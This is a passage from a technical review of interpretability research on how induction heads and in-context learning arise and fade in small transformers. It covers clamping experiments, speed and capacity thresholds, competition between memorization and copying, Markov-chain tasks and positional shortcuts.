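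Singh and colleagues then increased the number of characters or labels in the data. Either change delayed the induction head, but through a different subcircuit. More characters slowed learning of the match subcircuit but not the copy subcircuit, while more labels made copying much slower to learn but did not affect matching. They suggest that a larger set of characters requires a more precise match, and a larger set of labels a more precise copy. When they clamped only layer 1 and let the match and copy subcircuits develop together, both changes slowed learning and the difference between their effects disappeared.

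With more classes, the induction head forms later. When labels are fixed, more classes still favour in-context learning, presumably because they delay memorization even more.

The number of labels can also affect which circuit forms. With only two labels, researchers sometimes saw heads that attended to the wrong label. The network copied both labels from the context and then subtracted the wrong one, leaving the right answer. The researchers suspect that this solution does not develop with more labels because imperfect versions of it work for some pairs of labels and fail for others.

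The clamped runs used a single second-layer head, with the other seven switched off. Some clamps also meant that the network did not have to separate a token's own content from the content copied from its neighbour. The speeds may not carry over to ordinary training, but these simplifications are unlikely to have produced the contrast between characters and labels.

### Speed or capacity

As the number of classes grows, in-weights learning might give way to in-context learning because the network runs out of room to store the classes, or because storing them takes too long. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, tested both explanations in a transformer with one attention layer. They put each item and its label into the same token, so the network needs no previous-token head and has only the matching and copying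 steps of an induction head.

Each of the K items in the training set has a fixed label, +1 or −1, and every context shows 100 items, including the one the network has to classify. When K was far below about 10,000, the network memorized the labels and never learned in context. When K was far above that, it always learned in context and did not memorize. Near the threshold, the result depended on the random initial weights. In about 250 runs with K = 9,666, the network learned to copy either fairly early or not at all, with few cases in between.

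To explain this, Nguyen and Reddy treat the network's output as the sum of a memorized part and a part that comes from attention. Two numbers describe the second part: β is the strength of matching and w is the strength of copying. Early in training they change at the rates

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right)$$

where N is the number of items in the context. The quantity c₁ is the average probability that the memorized part still gives to the wrong label. It starts near 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the network memorizes. (The quantity c₂ also depends on memorizing and stays between 0 and 1.) Because c₁ multiplies both rates, progress in memorizing slows the growth of the copying circuit. The reverse does not happen until copying works, since the attention part has almost no effect on the loss before then.

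Memorizing thus limits the total amount of training that the copying circuit receives. That total is

$$I_K = 2\int_0^{\infty} c_1(t)\,dt$$

If the total exceeds what the circuit needs, the network learns to copy. If it falls short, memorization removes the remaining error first and copying never develops. A network without the capacity to memorize every item always learns to copy eventually, because c₁ never falls to zero and the total has no limit. Nguyen and Reddy expect the same for Zipfian data with an exponent of up to 1, where rare items that the network has not memorized make up most of the loss.

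They then trained the memorizing part alone on 500 to 50,000 items to measure how much training the copying circuit would receive in total. This total stayed finite, so capacity did not set the threshold in this network. The total grew in proportion to K^0.7, where K is the number of items, so ten times as many items would give the copying circuit about five times as much training. The training the circuit needs grows in proportion to N, so the threshold number of items should grow as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. The measured exponent in the one-layer transformer was 1.41. This match is good evidence for the speed account because the 0.7 came from runs without any attention.

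By this rule, doubling the context length raises the number of items needed for in-context learning by a factor of about 2.7. The rule may not hold for text, where a longer context usually contains more repetitions. In this setup, the context usually contains a single match however long it is, and the additional items only compete with it for attention.

### Two thresholds in one network

Nguyen and Reddy left open whether capacity matters elsewhere. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found signs of both limits in a single network. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences made from ten possible states. Each sequence comes from one of K Markov chains, which are tables giving the probability of each next state given the current one. The network predicts the next state at each position, as a language model does.

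An induction head can solve this task for any chain by averaging over what followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. A network that has memorized the K tables can instead use the sequence to identify the chain and then recall its probabilities. The second method predicts well from shorter sequences but fails on new chains.

Below about 94 chains, the network memorized and no induction head formed. Above that number, the head formed abruptly, at a time that did not depend on the number of chains, K. This is compatible with the delay that Singh's group found with more characters, because adding characters gives the head more things to tell apart, while adding chains leaves the number of states to match at ten.

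Gibson and colleagues tested the speed account with two interventions. When they slowed the learning of previous-state attention, which the induction head requires, without altering what the network could compute, the threshold roughly doubled. When they gave the network the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorizing, the threshold rose about tenfold. The first intervention is the cleaner test because the second also gives the network information it would otherwise have to work out. Both results support the view that the head forms only if it does so before the network has memorized the chains.

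A second threshold, near 7,000 chains, appears to depend on the network's capacity. Between the two thresholds, the head formed first and memorizing later replaced it. Above the second, the group expects the network to rely on the head indefinitely. They extrapolated the figure of 7,000 because the time before memorizing took over increased steeply with the number of chains. A separate estimate, from the share of chains the network had memorized, gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorizing circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns a chain's identity into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. This suggests that the network can identify the chains more easily than it can store and retrieve their probabilities.

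In this network, speed determines whether an induction head forms, and capacity determines whether memorizing can later replace it. Measuring only the final state would confuse the two, because a network with an intermediate number of chains first forms an induction head but ends up memorizing.

### Small regularities that help the head start

A partly formed induction head hardly lowers the loss, so its early growth can depend on minor features of the data. Researchers found such a feature in three of these four studies, the exception being the one by Singh's group. Removing the feature slowed or prevented copying, even though a finished copying circuit would have been just as useful without it.

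In Reddy's standard task there are 32 labels but only eight items in the context, so choosing any label from the context already improves on guessing. Reddy removed this advantage by using only eight labels and showing all of them in every context. Only two of six runs then learned to copy. In a simplified model, the initial pressure on the classifier to use labels from the context is

$$\frac{L-N}{L\,(2N+1)}$$

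where L is the number of labels. This comes to about 0.044 for 32 labels and to zero for eight. The number of labels therefore has two opposite effects. Having more labels than one context can show helps the circuit start, but a larger set also takes longer to copy accurately, as Singh's group found.

Nguyen and Reddy's task has only two labels, and one is usually a little more common in a given context. The target is slightly more likely to have that label, so copying from the context helps a little even before the network can match items. When the researchers gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, far fewer runs learned to copy, and in-context learning required many more items.

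Averaged over the Markov chains, a sequence is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. This regularity rewards attention to the previous state, which an induction head needs for a different purpose. Gibson and colleagues removed the regularity by redrawing the second-to-last state at random. In a simplified attention-only model, previous-state attention then grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to it, and so started more slowly.

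These features provide little of the information that a finished induction head uses. Two datasets with the same amount of repetition could therefore differ in how easily the head forms, and measures of repetition such as burstiness would not show the difference.

### In-context learning without an induction head

The memorizing circuit that Gibson and colleagues found also has a first-layer head that attends to the previous state, so this pattern alone does not identify an induction head. However, the memorizing circuit's second layer attends broadly over the sequence and averages information about all neighbouring pairs of states. The resulting vector represents the chain, and the group calls the circuit a task recognition head. When they replaced the vector with one from a sequence generated by a different chain, the network's predictions followed that chain. The function vector heads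 that Yin and Steinhardt studied have a similar effect in language models.

This circuit can also work for new chains. Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend evenly to all positions, which rules out an induction head. The network still learned to predict sequences from chains that were not in its training data, provided it trained on enough chains and its internal vectors were large enough. A network can therefore be accurate on new material without an induction head. For the classification task, Reddy's attention patterns provide evidence of an induction head, though only in a very small network.

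Accuracy also doesn't show how a change in the data works. In the image experiments, more classes seemed to help the network copy, but the clamped runs show that more classes make matching harder and delay the induction head, so the gain in in-context learning must come from slower memorizing. Repetition within the context probably helps the copying circuit directly, as Reddy proposed, but Singh and colleagues varied only the numbers of classes and labels in their clamped runs. Nobody has yet used clamping to find out which of the three subcircuits benefits from more repetition.

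## Training data under which in-context copying fades or lasts

A network can learn to copy from its context and later stop, even if the training data stay the same. In-context accuracy began to fall in some of the 2022 image experiments, and memorization replaced the induction head in some of Gibson and colleagues' runs.

A low in-context score at the end of training can have three causes. The induction head may never have formed. It may have formed and then been replaced by a competing mechanism. Or it may still be there while the model gets its answer in some other way. A rise and then a fall in accuracy rules out the first explanation, but researchers have to examine the heads to distinguish between the other two.

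### Training a hundred times longer

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the image experiment with 1,600 characters and other settings that had strongly favoured in-context learning, but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. In-context accuracy kept rising past 500,000 steps, peaked, and then declined until the ability had disappeared. Meanwhile, the training loss kept falling and in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The paper plots the decline in in-context accuracy but does not give a number for its size.

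The decline reported in 2022 occurred in runs where some contexts lacked the answer, so the network had to memorize labels. In the longer runs, every context contained the answer, so copying alone could in principle have solved the task. The network almost never saw the same sequence twice, because more than 10^27 sequences are possible. But the same characters recurred with the same labels across sequences (cross-sample repetition). At 32 sequences per step, each character was the query about 10,000 times in the first 500,000 steps and about a million times in 50 million steps.

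Changes to the data altered the height and timing of the peak and the speed of the decline:

| Change to the data | Peak of in-context accuracy | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More classes (1,600 to 12,800) | higher | gentler |
| More drawings per class (10 to 20) | higher | steeper |
| Many more drawings per class (20 to 160) | lower | steeper |
| Zipf exponent 1 instead of 0 | much later | gentle |
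| Zipf exponent 2 instead of 0 | no in-context learning | – |

In-context copying became stronger and lasted longer when the model trained on 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each than on 1,600 classes with 160 drawings each, although both sets contain the same number of image-label pairs. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is because each class appears less often. Moderate skew in class frequency has a similar effect on the rare classes. Copying still declined with either change.

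L2 regularization kept in-context copying from fading, at least for as long as the runs lasted. It adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss and so favours small weights. At moderate strengths in-context learning persisted and in-weights learning faded instead, but at higher strengths the decline in copying returned. The penalty helped when applied to the image-processing network or to the feed-forward layers, where other researchers have located memorized facts, but not when applied only to the attention layers. This suggests that copying fades because memorizing competes with it, as in Reddy's minimal network.

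Experiments with network size support the same conclusion. Wider networks had higher peaks and gentler declines, although extra width did not consistently help networks that had to copy, as it did those that had to memorize. Greater depth had no consistent effect.

To get closer to language, the group replaced the drawings with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, sorted into 3,200 classes of five similar tokens. Copying appeared with only some sets of initial weights, but it always faded, and did so sooner than with drawings. The sequences were still items and labels, not text. All of these experiments measured only accuracy, so they show that the networks stopped copying but not what happened to the heads.

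### A gate between copying and memory

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain the rise and fall with a simple mathematical model. (The first author is Bryan Chan. Stephanie Chan led the image experiments of 2022.) The model combines two predictors:

$$f = \alpha\,g + (1-\alpha)\,h$$

The in-weights predictor g uses only the query and stores a separate answer for each item. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to those whose items resemble the query, much as an induction head does. The gate α can vary with the input, and it favours the predictor with the lower expected loss on that input.

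The loss of g depends on experience. After N examples of an item, with C possible labels, its loss exceeds the best achievable value by roughly

$$\frac{C-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln N}{N}$$

The loss of h has a lower limit that more examples do not reduce. If k of the L labels in the context are wrong for the query, the limit is

$$\frac{k(1-\epsilon C)}{k+(L-k)\,e^{2\sqrt{B}}}+\epsilon(C-1)$$

Here B caps how sharply h can weight similar items over others, and ε is a small probability that h assigns to every label. Because of this cap, some weight always falls on the wrong labels.

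The paper illustrates its formulas with eight context items, ten labels, B = 1 and ε = 0.001. If three of the eight context labels are right, copying cannot bring the loss below about 0.19 nats. The loss from memory falls below that level after about 110 examples of the item, ignoring smaller terms in its formula. An item that is the query in one sequence out of 10 reaches this number after about 1,100 sequences, but one that is the query in one out of 10,000 needs about 1.1 million. The gate therefore soon switches to memory for common items, while copying works better for rare ones for a long time. With a fixed set of items, even the rare ones eventually become familiar, so copying should last longest when the data keep supplying items that the model has seldom seen.

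Whether copying lasts also depends on how reliably the context repeats the correct answer. Suppose each item has a main label but takes another label with probability p. If the context and the correct answer always share the same label, copying makes no errors, while recalling the main label from memory makes some. If the two labels vary independently, memory is wrong with probability p, and copying from a single example is wrong with probability 2p(1−p). For p = 0.1, these error rates are 10 percent for memory and 18 percent for copying.

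Each training sequence tests which predictor does better on new data. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that a gate trained on these sequences by common gradient methods approaches the best choice in hindsight. Their analysis leaves out how hard it is to learn the copying predictor h. It can therefore explain why a working copying mechanism loses influence, but it can't predict whether an induction head will form.

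#### Tests in transformers

The group trained two-layer transformers on ten classes of noisy vectors. Five common classes supplied 90 percent of the queries, and 90 percent of the contexts contained an item from the query's class. Networks trained on larger datasets copied less, and copying weakened first for the common classes. At intermediate dataset sizes, networks memorized the common classes and copied for the rare ones. With 95 rare classes instead of five, copying lasted up to larger dataset sizes before it faded. With enough noise in the vectors, copying did not fade at all, because memorization never became accurate enough.

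These results agree with the theory, but the main task was easier than the one an induction head solves. Each context held a single item, so the network only had to learn whether to copy that item's label, not which of several to copy. When contexts held four items and only one was relevant, the network never learned to copy. Also, the main comparison was between networks trained on different amounts of data for the same number of steps, not between early and late stages of one run.

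A test with handwritten characters tracked individual training runs. It used 20 common characters, 1,603 rare ones and two items per context. Copying appeared for the rare characters and then faded within 100,000 steps, by which time each rare character had been the query about 200 times. It never appeared for the common ones. With very noisy images, memory never became more accurate than copying, yet the transformer still stopped copying as the dataset grew. This result contradicts the theory, and it means that the relative accuracy of the two predictors is not the only influence on whether the transformer copies.

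In further runs, the answer was always in the context and the items had no noise, so both methods could solve the task perfectly. With one vector per context, copying persisted through millions of steps. With two characters per context, it weakened after a few million steps but did not disappear. The formula fits this difference, since copying has almost no unavoidable loss when the context contains no wrong labels. But these tests, like those of 2023, measured behaviour. The group looked at attention in only two of the small networks. There, the first layer attended to the context's label after training on 1,024 examples and to the query after training on about a million.

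### What takes the place of copying

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the heads directly in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*. They reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning in a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, trained on 12,800 character classes with fixed labels. Each context held two labeled characters, one of which was from the same class as the query.

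Copying gave way to what the researchers call context-constrained in-weights learning, in which the network has memorized which label belongs to which character but can use this knowledge only to select a label from the context. Suppose a character had the label 24 throughout training. In a test, that character is the query, and 24 appears in the context next to a different character. Late in training, the network chose 24 over the other label in the context in 98.7 percent of such cases. When the right label was missing from the context, the network produced it only 0.08 percent of the time, even after training 16 times as long (chance is about 0.008 percent).

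Swapping the two labels in the context made copying and memory give opposite answers, so the model's answer showed which strategy was dominant. Copying was dominant at first. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and then memory became dominant.

Under both strategies, second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output, and the first layer determines which label they attend to. While the network used in-context copying, first-layer heads attended from each label to the character before it, as previous-token heads do. Later they attended from each label to itself, and the second layer matched the query to the label paired with it in training.

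Singh and colleagues tested this by combining layers from different points in training. A network with its second layer from the end of training and its first layer from earlier snapshots reproduced the whole rise and fall of copying, except for the initial plateau. When they froze the first layer instead, behaviour stopped changing. The induction circuit had therefore formed, and then a competing mechanism replaced its first half while the second half remained in a different role. By the definition used here, the second-layer heads were no longer induction heads, although the function of their own weights had barely changed.

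#### How the competitor helps copying start

The shared layer also helps explain why copying appears if the network later stops using it. When the researchers reshuffled the labels in every sequence, so that only copying could work, the network went a long time without improving. When they gave it the second layer from the end of the ordinary run, it learned to copy quickly. Because that layer had once been part of a copying circuit, they repeated the test with second layers from a run in which only the competing strategy could work. Layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

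The order of the data therefore matters. Copying never appeared in a network that had fully developed the competing strategy before training on data where copying could also work. Copying also never appeared, even without a change of data, when there were only 1,600 classes with five drawings each, presumably because the competing strategy formed too quickly.

A simplified model reduces the network to four vectors, a, b, c and d, with target values marked by stars:

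$$\mathcal{L} = \left(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^* - d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

The symbol ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. The vectors b and c represent the shared second layer, a represents the first layer's role in copying, and d represents its role in the competing strategy. The last term penalizes having both a and d. In the simulations, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, so d takes longer to learn and copying develops first. If μ is above zero, copying alone cannot reduce the loss to zero, so d eventually grows and a shrinks to zero. If μ is zero, copying works as well as the competing strategy and lasts because it is learned faster.

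#### Exact matches make copying last

In the image task, μ could represent the difficulty of matching two different drawings of a character. Singh and colleagues removed this difficulty by making the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. Each class kept its 20 drawings across the training set, so the competing strategy was no harder to learn. Copying then remained dominant until the end of training.

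The same change worked in a 12-layer transformer like the one from 2023. Copying showed no sign of decline in the network trained with exact matches, but the evidence is weaker here because the network trained on ordinary drawings had not fully lost copying by the end either. These runs suggest why exact copies also made in-context learning more stable in the experiments by Bratulić and colleagues. Exact repetition of tokens may protect copying in language models too, but what follows a repeated token varies much more than a character's label does.

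### Signs of decline in models trained on text

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested whether in-context learning fades in models trained on natural text. They distinguished ordinary in-context learning from a stricter form that works even for a token the model has never seen. A language model represents each token by a vector, called an embedding, that is learned during training. To test the stricter form, they replaced a token's embedding with a random one, so that the model could learn about the token only from the surrounding text.

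The first test used MultiBERTs, a set of models trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words. Researchers trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states to tell nouns from adjectives in sentences such as "The dog is happy". When random embeddings replaced the noun and adjective, accuracy rose early in training and then fell to chance. For real words, the advantage of using context shrank during training, and it shrank faster for common words than for rare ones.

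This shows that models trained on natural text come to use context less, but not that they copy less, since telling a noun from an adjective does not require copying. A second test comes closer to measuring copying. Pythia-1.4B had to complete the pattern "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and was scored on whether it favoured Z over Y. Its accuracy climbed to nearly 100 percent with ordinary letters, but when an unseen token replaced X, accuracy rose early in training and later fell below chance.

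Anand and colleagues did not measure induction heads in either test. Other evidence suggests the heads survive training on text. Fully trained open models still have heads with high prefix-matching scores, and Olsson and colleagues saw no decline in in-context learning after the jump. Individual heads can still change roles, as some in Pythia did when they became function vector heads. In the unseen-token tests, the heads may have remained intact but stopped working on embeddings unlike any the model had learned. In Anand and colleagues' small artificial models, learned embeddings moved away from random ones, and the models lost the ability to handle unseen tokens as the embeddings came to encode nouns and adjectives.

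#### Resetting the embeddings

If learned embeddings cause the decline, erasing them repeatedly should prevent it. Anand and colleagues tested this on an artificial noun-and-adjective task with 10,000 words. Under normal training, the ability to handle unseen tokens faded at every level of skew, and at a Zipf exponent of 1.5 the models also failed on rare words. L2 regularization did not help. Resetting all embeddings every 1,000 steps preserved the ability but prevented the models from memorizing anything about particular words. When the resets stopped partway through training, the models memorized common words and used the context for rare and unseen ones. Resetting changes the training procedure, not the data, but its effect is similar to periodically giving every word a new identity.

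The group used a milder version on GPT-2 large, which was already trained. During 2,000 steps of further training on Wikipedia text, they temporarily replaced about 10 percent of the tokens with random embeddings. Accuracy on the "All X are Y" task with an unseen token rose from 2 to 93 percent, while accuracy with ordinary letters barely changed. Further training without the replacements left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. This quick recovery suggests that most of the necessary circuitry was still there, though the group did not examine the attention heads to check.

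Bryan Chan and colleagues trained Gemini Nano 1, a Google language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorize the answers to eight questions about where people live. Half used real names and cities and half used invented ones. The researchers then told the model that each person lived in "Kjheergg", an invented city, and asked again. The original model answered "Kjheergg" all eight times. The retrained model did so four times, gave the memorized city twice and produced a distorted name twice. When the prompt named Toronto instead, the retrained model almost always answered "Toronto". Memorized facts can therefore override the context in a real language model, but eight questions asked after pretraining are weak evidence about whether copying fades during pretraining. The group did not compare the model's attention heads before and after the extra training, so it is unclear whether the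 training weakened them or only outweighed their contribution to the answer.

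## Artificial token sequences that reward copying or a simpler rule

Several groups have trained small transformers to predict each next symbol in sequences generated by a program, a task closer to text than the image experiments. Because the researchers write the rule that generates the sequences, they can work out in advance how well a network would do by memorizing, counting symbols, looking at a fixed position or copying.

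### A new Markov chain for every sequence

Gibson's group generated its sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, so a network could memorize the chains' tables, which give the probability of each next symbol based on the current one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used a new random table for every training sequence, so a network could not use what followed a symbol in one sequence to predict what would follow it in another.

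The network therefore has to estimate the table from the sequence itself. Suppose there are three symbols and the sequence so far is A B A C B A B C A. The earlier As were followed by B, C and B. If every table was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate of the probability that j comes after i is

$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k}$$

where c_ij counts how often j has followed i, N_i counts how often anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. Here B gets (2+1)/(3+3), or 1/2, C gets 1/3 and A gets 1/6. The added 1 leaves some probability for A following A, which hasn't happened yet but may. Its influence fades as the sequence grows. After 30 earlier As with the same proportions, B would get 21/33, close to its observed share of two thirds.

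Edelman and colleagues use the term "statistical induction head" for an induction head that makes this kind of estimate, because it copies the continuations in proportion to their frequency instead of picking one.

A cruder rule ignores order and counts how often each symbol has occurred. In the example, A has occurred four times, B three times and C twice, so this rule gives A the highest probability, although the pair counts give it the lowest. The rule still beats guessing on average, because most tables make some symbols more common than others.

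Edelman and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers, mostly on sequences of 100 tokens with two or three different symbols. At first the networks gave every symbol the same probability. Their predictions soon matched the single-symbol counts, then changed little for a long time. Then the loss dropped quickly to nearly the best achievable value, and the predictions matched the pair counts. By that point the two layers showed the attention pattern of an induction head. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though the final drop came at somewhat different times. A one-layer transformer never improved on single-symbol counts, even with eight times as much training.

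When each symbol depended on the two before it, a network with three heads per layer went through a fourth stage of learning. It learned single-symbol counts first, then pair counts, then triple counts.

### How a simpler rule delays copying

Edelman and colleagues tested whether the plateau at single-symbol counts helps or hinders the formation of the induction head by varying how useful those counts are for predicting the next symbol. A chain with two symbols is defined by the probability that A follows A and the probability that A follows B. If both are 0.9, the next symbol is A nine times in ten whatever came before, so a network can predict it just by counting symbols. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, each symbol tends to repeat itself, but A and B are equally common in the long run, so counting symbols is no better than guessing.

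The group trained networks on chains near each extreme and on mixtures in between, then tested them all on the original chains. Networks whose training data made single-symbol counts useless learned pair counts much faster and had no long plateau.

However, this comparison makes the simple rule useless and increases the reward for the complex one at the same time. When single-symbol counts predict almost perfectly, pair counts add almost nothing, so training does little to favor an induction head. The faster learning could come from either change, and the group claims only that the simpler rule may delay the induction head.

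A simplified model gives a separate reason to think that the simple rule hinders the formation of induction heads. One set of weights determines how far back the first layer looks, and another determines which symbols the second layer matches. Within each set, all weights start equal. Edelman and colleagues calculated the effect of the first training steps for two symbols. In the first step, the matching weights moved in the right direction, growing about four times as much for identical symbols as for different ones. But the look-back weights came to favour the current position over the previous one. A network that looks at the current position and matches everything is counting single symbols. The weight for looking one position back became the largest only after the second step.

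If the two symbols are equally common in every chain, the early push towards the current position disappears. Edelman and colleagues also proved that this model can learn to use pair counts in two training steps if the second step uses only such chains.

The simplified model spent little or no time predicting from single-symbol counts, so it does not reproduce the long plateau. It does predict that the first layer, while learning to look one position back, will also start to favour looking back three, five and other odd numbers of positions, although none of these helps. The real two-layer transformers showed this pattern shortly before their final drop in loss.

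In Reddy's labelling task, by contrast, an easy partial rule (choosing any label from the context) helped the induction head start to form. The two results are compatible if a partial rule's effect depends on which parts of the network it trains. Choosing a label from the context requires carrying a label to the output, which the finished head must also do. Counting symbols draws the first layer towards the wrong position. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

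### Tokens whose continuation changes between sequences

When every sequence has its own table of transition probabilities, memorizing a table doesn't help a model predict other sequences. In natural language, however, much of what a model learns about word order holds in every document. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) combined the two situations. In its task, all sequences share one table, except after a few trigger tokens. Each trigger is always followed by the same output token within a sequence, but these outputs are reassigned for each new sequence. A network therefore does best by storing the shared table in its weights and taking the triggers' outputs from the context. A two-layer transformer trained on these sequences developed an induction head.

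*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) compares the triggers to words such as "Avada", which is often followed by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter, or "neural" in texts about machine learning. These phrases recur within a document, but they are the same in every document, so a model can also memorize them. A character's surname in a new novel matches the task more closely.

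The same paper argues that sequences from an ordinary table of transitions often lack consistent repeated pairs, and that this prevents an induction head from forming. But inconsistency alone is not enough to prevent it, since the head formed in the experiments of Edelman's group even though any symbol could follow any other. The important difference is that their table changed with every sequence, so the model could not memorize it instead of copying.

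In a trigger task, the choice of trigger tokens affects how general the induction head is. When Bietti and colleagues used the same triggers throughout training, the head was active only for those tokens, which suggests that the attention layer had stored a list of them. When they drew new triggers at random for each sequence, the head was active on every repeated token, which is much closer to the general mechanism that Olsson's group described. The narrower head would probably score low on a prefix-matching test with random tokens, even though it copies reliably after the triggers it was trained on.

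The general head also responds to repeated tokens that are not triggers. The shared table gives better predictions for these tokens, so the rest of the network has to select which prediction to use. In Bryan Chan's model of memory and copying, a gate does this.

How much copying can help also depends on how often triggers appear and which outputs follow them. A trigger that appears only once in a sequence has no earlier output to copy, so the frequency of triggers determines how many positions there are where an induction head lowers the loss. Copying helps less when the outputs are usually the tokens that would have followed the trigger anyway, because the shared table already predicts most of them.

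### Between one chain and endless new ones

With one shared table, memorizing is enough, and with a new table for every sequence, it is useless. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied the range in between. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 tokens from sets of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten symbols each. Gibson's group later used much the same task. Park and colleagues followed the networks' predictions through training and found that four rules could account for them:

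| Source of the prediction | Using single-symbol counts | Using pair counts |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized chains | Favour the chains whose usual symbol frequencies fit the context | Favour the chains whose transition probabilities fit the context |
| The context alone | Predict symbols in proportion to how often they have occurred | Predict symbols in proportion to how often they have followed the current one |

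Only the rule in the bottom right corner is the work of an induction head. The two rules that rely on memory average over the stored chains:

$$P(j \mid i, \text{context}) \propto \sum_{n} p_n\, L_n\, T_n(i,j)$$

T_n(i, j) is the probability in chain n that j follows i, p_n is the share of training sequences that come from chain n, and L_n is the probability that chain n would produce the context. The rules differ only in how they calculate L_n. One multiplies the long-run frequencies of the symbols in the context, and the other multiplies the probabilities of the transitions between them, which identifies the chain much more precisely.

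Two tests show which rule a network follows. Shuffling the context destroys information about pairs but keeps the single-symbol counts, so predictions get much worse only if the network was using pairs. To detect memorized chains, Park and colleagues gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to the training chains than to an equal number of newly drawn random ones.

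After 839 training steps, predictions for new chains improved only slowly as the number of training chains rose to 64, where they improved abruptly. With larger sets, the networks predicted new chains almost as well as familiar ones. The jump at 64 is close to the threshold of about 94 that Gibson's group found, given that Park and colleagues tested only powers of two.

The outcome also depended on how long training lasted. Networks trained on few chains relied on memory, and those trained on many relied on the context. With an intermediate number, they began with memory, switched to the context, and slowly went back to memory. In a run with 128 chains, the induction head appeared after about 600 steps. Predictions for new chains then gradually got worse, while those for the training chains did not. Gibson's group also saw this return to memory. Park and colleagues attribute it to the training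 loss. Memory eventually predicts the training chains better than a rule that works for any chain, so it replaces that rule.

To follow this competition, Park and colleagues described each network's predictions as a weighted mixture of the four rules. They chose the weights using only sequences from the training chains, but the mixture still predicted when performance on new chains would improve and when it would decline. A good fit does not prove that the network contains four separate mechanisms, though the researchers have what they call preliminary evidence from inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains' tables from its feed-forward layers after it had gone back to predicting from memory, but not while it was predicting from pair counts in the context.

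#### What moves the threshold

How hard a dataset is to memorize depends on the number of symbols in each chain as well as the number of chains. When the chains had two symbols instead of ten, prediction from pair counts in the context was almost never the dominant strategy, even with 2,048 chains. A two-symbol transition table has only 2 independent probabilities, compared with 90 for a ten-symbol table, so memorizing 2,048 chains requires storing about 4,100 numbers instead of about 184,000.

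A network four times as wide needed 1,024 chains before the induction head's rule appeared, 16 times as many as the standard network. Park and colleagues conclude that the wider network memorizes faster, since its greater width should not make it harder to infer transitions from the context. This seems to conflict with the image experiments of 2023, in which wider networks kept in-context learning for longer. However, Park and colleagues held estimated computation constant, so the wider network also trained on fewer tokens, and width may not account for the whole increase in the number of chains needed.

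How the input was represented also mattered. When each token encoded the latest transition as well as the current symbol, the network could count pairs without first building a previous-token head, and it skipped the stage of recalling chains from single-symbol counts. The induction head formed much later when a learned vector for each position replaced rotary position encoding, which represents relative distances. The same number of chains can therefore produce an induction head in one network and not in another.

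### When position gives the answer away

A network can also avoid matching tokens if the answer's position is predictable. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) trained networks on sequences containing ℓ random tokens, a trigger, an output token, another ℓ random tokens and the trigger again. The network has to give the output token. If the second trigger is at position p, the answer is always at position (p + 1)/2. For example, when ℓ is 3, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. The network can therefore find the answer without looking at any token, which Kawata and colleagues call a positional shortcut.

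The shortcut always gives the right answer on the training data, but it fails when the two stretches of random tokens have different lengths. For example, with one token before the first trigger and five between the output and the second trigger, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. A network that has learned the shortcut gives the token at position 5 instead. An induction head finds the right answer whether or not the two lengths match.

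The shortcut is easier to learn when ℓ varies little between training sequences. Kawata and colleagues measure this with what they call the max-sum ratio:

$$R = \frac{\max_{\ell}\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_{\ell}\; q_\ell/\ell}$$

where q_ℓ is the share of training sequences with length ℓ. Every length trains its own positional link, such as the one from position 9 to position 5, but all lengths train the same link between a trigger and the token after its earlier occurrence. The numerator is the strength of the strongest positional link, and the denominator is the strength of the match that an induction head makes. Both divide by ℓ because longer sequences spread the early training signal over more tokens.

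If ℓ is always 3, R is 1. If ℓ takes each value from 3 to 8 equally often, R falls to about 0.27. With the six values from 13 to 18, R is about 0.20, because their contributions are closer to equal. A low R therefore means more variety, and longer sequences lower R even if the number of different lengths stays the same.

Kawata and colleagues prove that the outcome changes at a ratio proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of different trigger tokens. Well below that ratio, the network learns to copy correctly, whatever the two lengths are. Well above it, the network fails on some sequences with unequal lengths. The theorem doesn't give the exact constant, so it can't be used to predict whether training on a dataset with a ratio of, say, 0.27 will succeed.

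More triggers lower the threshold because the network has to learn a separate match for each trigger, while the same positional links work for all of them. Singh's group likewise found that matching was learned more slowly with more characters. A larger set of items also hinders memorization, but it does not hinder a positional shortcut, which ignores what the items are.

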